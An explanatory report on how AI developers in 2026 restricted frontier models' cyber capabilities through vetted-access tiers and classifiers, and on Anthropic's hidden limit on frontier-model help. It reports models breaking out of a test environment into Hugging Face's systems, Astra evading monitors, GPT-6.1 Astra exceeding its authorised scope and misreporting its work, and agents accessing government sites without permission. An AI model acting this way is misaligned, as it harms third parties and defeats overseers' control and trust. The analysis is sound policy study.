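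AISI's harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment.

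These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is still serious because criminals can choose weakly defended targets.

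In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 thus did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. With only ten attempts each, even the difference between six successes and three could easily be luck. AISI's shorter tasks couldn't separate the models either, because both solved nearly all of the longest ones.

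Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, citing results like these and the absence of any catastrophe after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. The most thorough attempt to settle the matter, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, found that part of the disagreement came from confusion over versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one.

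Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single scale and fitted a trend to models released since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at exploits because GPT-5.5 came close to it mainly on tests where both scored near the maximum.

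This review is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Much of the 7-month lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulations, and a benchmark on stealing cryptocurrency that Anthropic helped develop. Only AISI's results come from a tester outside the company. But the academic benchmarks are scored fully or partly automatically, which leaves a company less room to overstate its own model's performance.

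The 7 months also give a rough idea of how long a head start could last. If the earlier trend had continued, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. That is slightly sooner than Anthropic's June forecast implied.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Partners reported many more severe flaws after April, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. A Mythos scan of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, found one low-severity flaw. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos worked better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves the people who check its reports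 a lot of time.

### Could a cheaper model find the same flaws?

The best-known objection to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them with open weights, the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One was the old OpenBSD flaw. The other was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take over a machine remotely.

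All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled the code secure. Fort concluded that a good system around a model matters more than the model, and that much of this ability was already available to anyone.

But the models had a lot of help. Fort gave them only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, and for FreeBSD also told them which value came from the network. Someone searching an operating system for unknown flaws has thousands of functions to choose from and doesn't know which, if any, are flawed.

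False alarms make searching a whole program for a flaw much harder than a test that hands the model the flawed function. If a program has 10,000 functions and one has a serious flaw, a model that always flags the flawed function but also flags one in five safe ones will raise about 2,000 false alarms. Someone still has to find the real flaw among them. The test leaves out this work, and it can't show the false alarms because it includes no safe code.

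After a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. Three still reported a flaw every time, and only one model was right in every run on both the flawed and repaired versions. Fort took this as confirmation that the surrounding system has to catch such errors, which is reasonable, but the experiment did not include such a system. Fort also said that it did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided.

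Two other security companies tested models with less help, and got different answers.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the whole file containing each flaw, with eight attempts per model. None, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fully identified either flaw. When Semgrep gave them only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 picked out the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, but most models still struggled to explain the OpenBSD flaw completely.

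Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate method. The model first divided the file into chunks. A separate copy then examined each chunk and could look up other code to check possible flaws. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, as well as one in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the flaw in FFmpeg or another in the encryption library wolfSSL.

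Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts with Semgrep's simple instruction, and found it in all three with Vidoc's method. This supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters a lot. Vidoc did start from the right file, but Anthropic's method assigns a copy of the model to each file, so one copy would eventually have reached that file. Vidoc did not test how many false alarms its method would raise across a whole operating system.

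All three companies drew conclusions that suit the products they sell. Still, their results together make it hard to believe that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws. Anthropic didn't quite claim that, either. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to start using public models immediately, since Opus 4.6 had found severe flaws almost everywhere they looked.

However, none of the three companies had a model build and run a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they would do it, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody tested them. Cheng and colleagues say the ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. AISI's simulations and the academic benchmarks also found the largest improvement in exploit development. The added risk of releasing Mythos Preview was therefore mostly that it could help people turn flaws into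 attacks. This suggests a narrower restriction that lets anyone search for flaws but only vetted users write exploits. Anthropic chose roughly this rule for its later public models, but in April it had no safeguard that could reliably distinguish searching for flaws from writing exploits.

### From 50 organisations to three tiers

Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios. On 2 June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to over 200. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also got access.

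Anthropic chose the new members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Yet in the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many to pick by hand.

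In August, Anthropic began offering the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more defenders, partly through other security companies' products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers who fix flaws.

The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program, a trusted-access scheme. Until then, the program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

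| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| What applicants must show | Identity or business registration; a description of their security work | Proof of real testing work, such as an accreditation, credit for a discovered flaw, or certified staff | Authority to test such systems; which tasks the Red Team tier does not allow |
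| Security controls | Multi-factor login; software access keys replaced weekly (stricter from 15 December) | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

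This is a big improvement for the small bank that was not on anyone's list. It can apply for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a suspected flaw is real, and may get an answer in two days. An independent researcher can also apply, with a passport and a paid subscription instead of an employer's reference. But the bank needs a proper testing team to get access for writing exploits for test attacks, and the researcher cannot get that access.

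The programme also changed Anthropic's selection criteria. In June, an organisation qualified because many people depended on its software. Under the new rules, an applicant for Specialized Access must show that its work involves attacking critical infrastructure with permission, and running that infrastructure is not enough. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models. A power company that joined in June can therefore keep access that an identical company might not get if it applied today.

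Approval has limits in every tier. Anthropic bans some activities outright, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. It also normally requires users to let it keep their data so it can check for misuse. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lets the company refuse applicants for reasons that have little to do with their skill or honesty. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

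## How did OpenAI and Google decide who gets their cyber capabilities?

OpenAI began vetting security professionals two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but took precautions in case it could.

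Customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex without special approval, but if a classifier detected signs of hacking, OpenAI passed the work to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* indicates that these checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a programmer who set one off could lose access to the newer model until they verified their identity. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic and hoped that few customers would need verification.

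OpenAI named its verification scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could prove their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. Even approved users were not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives two reasons for the scheme. Knowing who is asking helps with ambiguous requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI also expected many capable models, some with open weights, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to benefit first. It offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

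### Checking identity or choosing by importance

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic's project included about 50 organisations at the time. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, but one line seems to respond to it. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it wanted to automate over time.

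An identity check shows that an applicant is a real person the developer can trace. It works as well for a volunteer who maintains one small program as for a bank, and software can do most of the checking. But it reveals little about what the applicant intends. A verified user planning a robbery may still get help, although OpenAI would know whom to report.

Anthropic chose partners by importance, which has a different advantage because one repair by Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of people. But attackers can still target a small bank that is not a partner.

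A short list of partners also gives more people access than it seems to. If 50 organisations each gave access to 75 employees, the limit Anthropic later set for its Red Team tier, 3,750 people could use the model, which is not obviously fewer than OpenAI's "thousands". The more important difference may be that a large employer has a security department to watch its staff, while only OpenAI watches a researcher who works alone.

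In the same post, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. An identity check was not enough to get access, and OpenAI at first offered the model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access where it could not see what users were doing, for example if a customer did not let it keep any data or reached the model through another company's platform.

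### "Fear-based marketing"

On a podcast released on 21 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview, but conceded that some of the concern was real. On 30 April, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to selected defenders. A limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure began on 7 May.

This looks hypocritical. Nine days after Altman's remark, OpenAI was restricting a model because of the same danger. It was also choosing the first users by what they protected, two weeks after it objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

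Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 and restricted only a more permissive variant. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company intended the variant to refuse fewer requests, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* described OpenAI's approach as more open than Anthropic's.

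In an example from OpenAI's post, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site uses an affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. It refuses a further request to attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for doing so. The bank would need only ordinary Trusted Access to prove its flaw on a test copy of its payment software, but it would need GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack the live payment system, even with permission.

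OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in much the same way a week before the podcast came out, so its decision on GPT-5.5-Cyber was not a reversal. The charge of hypocrisy therefore applies more to Altman's remarks than to OpenAI's access decisions, because he criticised a rival for dramatising a danger that OpenAI already took seriously enough to vet its own users.

The quarrel reflected a real disagreement about safeguards. In April, Anthropic considered its own safeguards unready, while OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models. OpenAI also expected versions of them to be good enough for the more powerful models coming next. Its post gave no figures to support this.

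### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue roughly amounted to switching off a classifier for individual customers. OpenAI can't do this with refusals that a model learned in training, so Red offers separately trained models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model complied with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login.

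| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue thus made almost no difference to this kind of work, though it may help much more with ordinary defence, which the test did not cover. The test also measured whether a model responded, not whether its response was correct. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at ExploitGym. But Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at ExploitBench under the standard step limit. Much of Red's benefit therefore comes from fewer refusals.

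By late November, access depended on both the tier and the model. OpenAI listed these rules:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Not needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Main uses | Reviewing and patching code | Assessing reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks, research on new flaws |
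| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a further approval |

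OpenAI now checks individuals much more strictly than it did in February. It says an applicant needs a paid plan and at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key. The account stops accepting passwords, as well as codes sent by email or text message, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. The applicant then verifies their identity and registers the key for Daybreak.

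Passing all these checks doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion is the kind of judgement about importance that OpenAI seemed to reject in April. Red has also become more exclusive. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

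OpenAI has also sought out defenders who might not apply on their own. It describes a meeting with utility companies from 40 US states and the District of Columbia. Together, these companies serve more than half the country's population. OpenAI also announced a pilot to train state and local defenders, since access is of little use to, for example, a water company whose staff don't know how to use it.

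### Hugging Face and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

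Vetting customers would not have prevented it, because no malicious customer was involved. A bank with honest staff can still do damage if its model attacks a system nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI therefore needed some safeguards to stop criminals from using Astra and others to stop Astra from exceeding its instructions.

The break-in delayed Astra, although Astra was not involved in it. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face, where a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

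That is a large improvement, but the test closely resembles an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it provides less evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had made monitoring its second line of defence, behind the model's own training.

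OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". The head start on the general model was very short, but OpenAI kept the advanced cyber capabilities restricted for much longer.

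Forlini reports that the testers with full access included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI chose them for their importance, their skill or their value as customers. According to Forlini, OpenAI also regards security sales as a critical source of revenue. Nearly three months after the launch, most Blue users were still waiting for their promised turn.

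### What the false alarms cost

Astra's monitors can interrupt work unrelated to hacking, particularly when the model works for a long time without supervision. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue. When a company's software uses the model through the API, the task stops, so a program repair left to run overnight could stop after ten minutes.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected its limits to keep some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws. OpenAI wrote that false alarms would happen "occasionally" but gave no rate in its September announcement, so customers could not estimate how much work they would lose.

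When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help responding to the July attack, they refused. Forlini reports that the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. Trusted access helps only defenders who have applied before they need it, because someone under attack can't wait days for a decision.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reported a cancellation, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay. OpenAI's November list of models includes GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the company skipped that version.

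The reason OpenAI gave was the model's own behaviour, not the risk that criminals might misuse it, although the headlines mentioned security. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Ha that GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks. However, it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. It also scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

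OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from both ordinary customers and trusted defenders. That makes sense, because vetting users would not have solved the problem. Even an honest customer can't rely on a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports its work.

The timing could fit more than one motive. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after finding that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The day after the announcement, AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a show of caution may have been useful there. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was on the same day, and a company would normally want to present a new model at such an event.

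### Google's 13 days

Google started with smaller models. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security version of its fast, cheap Flash model, for governments and trusted partners. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gave defenders a newer version, 3.8 Flash Cyber. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) reports over 650 partners, about three times as many as Project Glasswing had in June.

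Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes these partners as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google thus selects partners mainly by their importance, as Anthropic did in the spring, though being a Google Cloud customer evidently also helps.

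On 30 September, Google gave Fairwind defenders its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, they got the model without its cyber guardrails, so they had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's Blue users. Kovacs also reports that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

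Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that Google would widen access after more testing and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. Paying subscribers would get access next. Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, noted that a general launch had no confirmed date. It came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

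Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users then need time to install the fix. If Google had been waiting for defenders to fix the flaws Argon could find, it would have had to wait much longer.

The wait makes more sense as time to finish testing and prepare safeguards for the public. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, also reports that the defenders' version had no cyber guardrails, which implies that Google intended to put them on the public version. If so, defenders kept an advantage after 13 October, because their version would answer requests that the public one would refuse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, sets out Google's approach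 to safety.

Google also had commercial reasons to launch in stages. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major model for June that never came out. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google also said it was short of computing capacity. On the day Argon launched, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model disappointing in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

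Doubts about quality could explain why Google's flagship was late, but they don't explain the 13 days well, because that is too little time to make a disappointing model good. If Google had such doubts, a small launch did let it announce that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks while few outsiders could try it. The shortage of computing power fits the order of release better, since letting in a few groups at a time limits demand. It would also explain why paying subscribers got access before everyone else. Safety explains that less well, because a subscription is weak evidence that someone is trustworthy.

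None of this rules out the safety reason, and Google may well have needed the time for both testing and capacity. Outsiders could have checked that reason more easily if Google had announced on 30 September which test results it was waiting for.

### How the three policies compare in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all give the public a frontier model and reserve some of its cyber capabilities for vetted defenders. They differ in whom they vet and what approved users can access.

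| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Claude Fable, with exploit development blocked | GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard cyber safeguards | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Programme for defenders | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Place for individuals | Lowest of three tiers | Lower of two tiers | Aimed at governments, companies and other organisations |
| Most permissive access | Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews case by case with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with a further approval | Argon without cyber guardrails, for selected defenders |

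Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have become more alike since April. Anthropic started with a list of partners and later let individuals apply, while OpenAI started with identity checks and later reserved its most permissive models for organisations. Independent researchers used to get more access from OpenAI but now get more from Anthropic, whose lowest tier includes its Mythos models for defensive work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue no longer reduces refusals on the company's newest flagship model.

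## When does a safety rule also shut out competitors?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale for the first time. It released two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations, starting with members of Project Glasswing. The versions had the same weights and differed only in their safeguards. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

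Classifiers checked requests to Fable 5. In Claude's apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice saying so. Software that used the API got a refusal with a reason, unless its developer had set up a fallback. One kind of request was handled differently.

| Request | What users of Claude's apps got at launch | Did a notice tell them? | Exception for vetted users |
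|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and exploit development | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Yes | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| Most biology and chemistry | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Yes | Planned for selected researchers |
| Suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities) | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Yes | None announced |
| Building frontier language models | A deliberately weaker answer from Fable 5 | No | None announced |

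This design helped Anthropic's business as well as safety, because the company could sell the model's general abilities to everyone while restricting the riskiest ones. Axios called selective access "the best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both were considering going public.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions overall, but they affected some kinds of work much more. The Anthropic system card gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on practical tasks they carry out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because about a fifth of its attempts triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 had to finish them. The safeguards removed more than two-thirds of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8.

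Blocking exploits does little to keep rival AI companies out of the market. Three other rules in the same launch could shut rivals out much more directly: the limit on building frontier models, the block on distillation, and a requirement that Anthropic keep business customers' data for 30 days.

### Help with building frontier models

Anthropic disclosed the limit on frontier-model development on page 13 of a 319-page system card, but did not mention it in the launch post. The limit covered pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of the model.

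Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That small share could still include every frontier developer in the world, since 0.1% of 100,000 organisations is 100. The secrecy also affected many people whose requests Anthropic never limited. An engineer who got bad advice about a training fault couldn't know whether it was an ordinary mistake or a result of the limit.

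Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems, possibly without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic rightly said that such a ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. A company that signs up under false names will not obey a contract that a university probably would.

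Still, the rule fits neither reason closely. If the problem is the overall pace of AI, Anthropic's own research contributes a great deal to it, and the company kept its best model for that research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, made this objection, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). If the problem is careless developers, careful ones should be exempt, but the rule applied according to the subject of a request, regardless of the user's own safeguards.

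It is also unclear how much Fable 5 could have sped up a rival in June. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model did not seem close to replacing its own researchers, and that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress for any sustained period. The worry still had some basis, because a model can help a rival's engineers without replacing them, but the evidence for this danger in June was weaker than the evidence on biological weapons. The worry has become more credible since November, when Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met.

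Anthropic could have adopted a narrower rule that kept the limit for the general public but exempted developers who showed that they had good safeguards, much as it exempts vetted security teams. Large rivals might have refused to show their safety work to a competitor, so an outside body might have had to do the vetting. Academic researchers would have been easier to exempt.

They also have the most to lose, because OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models to help their engineers, while a university or nonprofit group has nothing comparable. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and most recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden limit "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that it would hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That overstates the rule, which targeted building frontier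 language models, not medical AI. But classifiers make mistakes, and under the hidden version a cancer researcher affected by one would never have found out.

### What changed after the outcry

Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and said it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology do.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so the developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and have it ready sooner, with very few false alarms. The company has since called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

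The explanation is technically plausible. People who are refused can reword the request until it works, but they may not try to get around a safeguard if they only get a slightly worse answer and don't notice. However, the same is true of criminals asking for exploits. Anthropic had made its safeguards against hacking and biological weapons visible from the start, so it is odd that it hid the one against the danger it was least certain about.

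The visible version may also interrupt more harmless work. According to Goldman, Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. Researchers may therefore run into the limit more often than before, but they can then switch to another company's model.

The reversal shows that Anthropic could do without the secrecy, and that public criticism could change its policy within a day or two. It is very little help in working out why Anthropic wanted the limit, because a company trying to slow down either careless developers or its rivals would have kept the limit and dropped the secrecy once it angered customers. One heading in the revised system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". That phrase is hardly an admission that Anthropic aimed to hold back rivals, since the terms of service already described the banned activity as developing competing models.

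Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, concluded that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to alter its models silently to achieve its policy preferences. This problem remains after the reversal because, even with the new notices, customers can't see whether Anthropic is applying some other limit without one.

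Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the limit entirely. *Behold Mythos!* makes a similar objection, comparing the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's.

That objection applies to much of the industry. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for its Gemini API contain a similar ban. Companies can write such terms for commercial reasons, without citing safety. Anthropic went further by building its ban into the product and justifying it as a safety measure. A contract works only if the company notices a breach and acts on it, whereas a classifier takes effect immediately, including against people who have broken no rule.

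Anthropic's terms ban the use of any Claude model to develop a competitor, yet when the classifier suspects a user of doing this, the user still gets help from Opus 4.8, another Claude model. This makes more sense if Anthropic expects many flagged requests to be innocent, or if it mainly wants to keep its best model from rivals.

### The block on distillation

Anthropic had previously found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. It worried that the people making these copies could release them without safeguards. Requests to Fable 5 that looked like part of a copying attempt (known as distillation) therefore went to Opus 4.8 instead.

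This rule fits its stated danger better than the limit on frontier-model development does. Someone who distils a model copies its abilities but not the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside it. Fable 5 would have provided few exploits to copy, because its cyber classifiers block them. But hacking skill grows with general coding ability, so a rival who copies Fable 5's coding ability may also gain some hacking skill, though how much is hard to say.

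In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that Anthropic had published too few facts about the attacks for outsiders to fully believe its account. He suspected that distillers were tricking models into revealing their reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and that developers could not fully prevent this without making the models less intelligent. If Chinese companies were paying for ordinary answers, even if this broke the developers' terms, Lambert had little sympathy for developers who wanted governments to step in.

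Anthropic gave more detail in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Until then, an API customer could rewrite earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, and distillers had used this to extract the reasoning. Anthropic removed the option for new API accounts and planned to remove it for everyone on future models.

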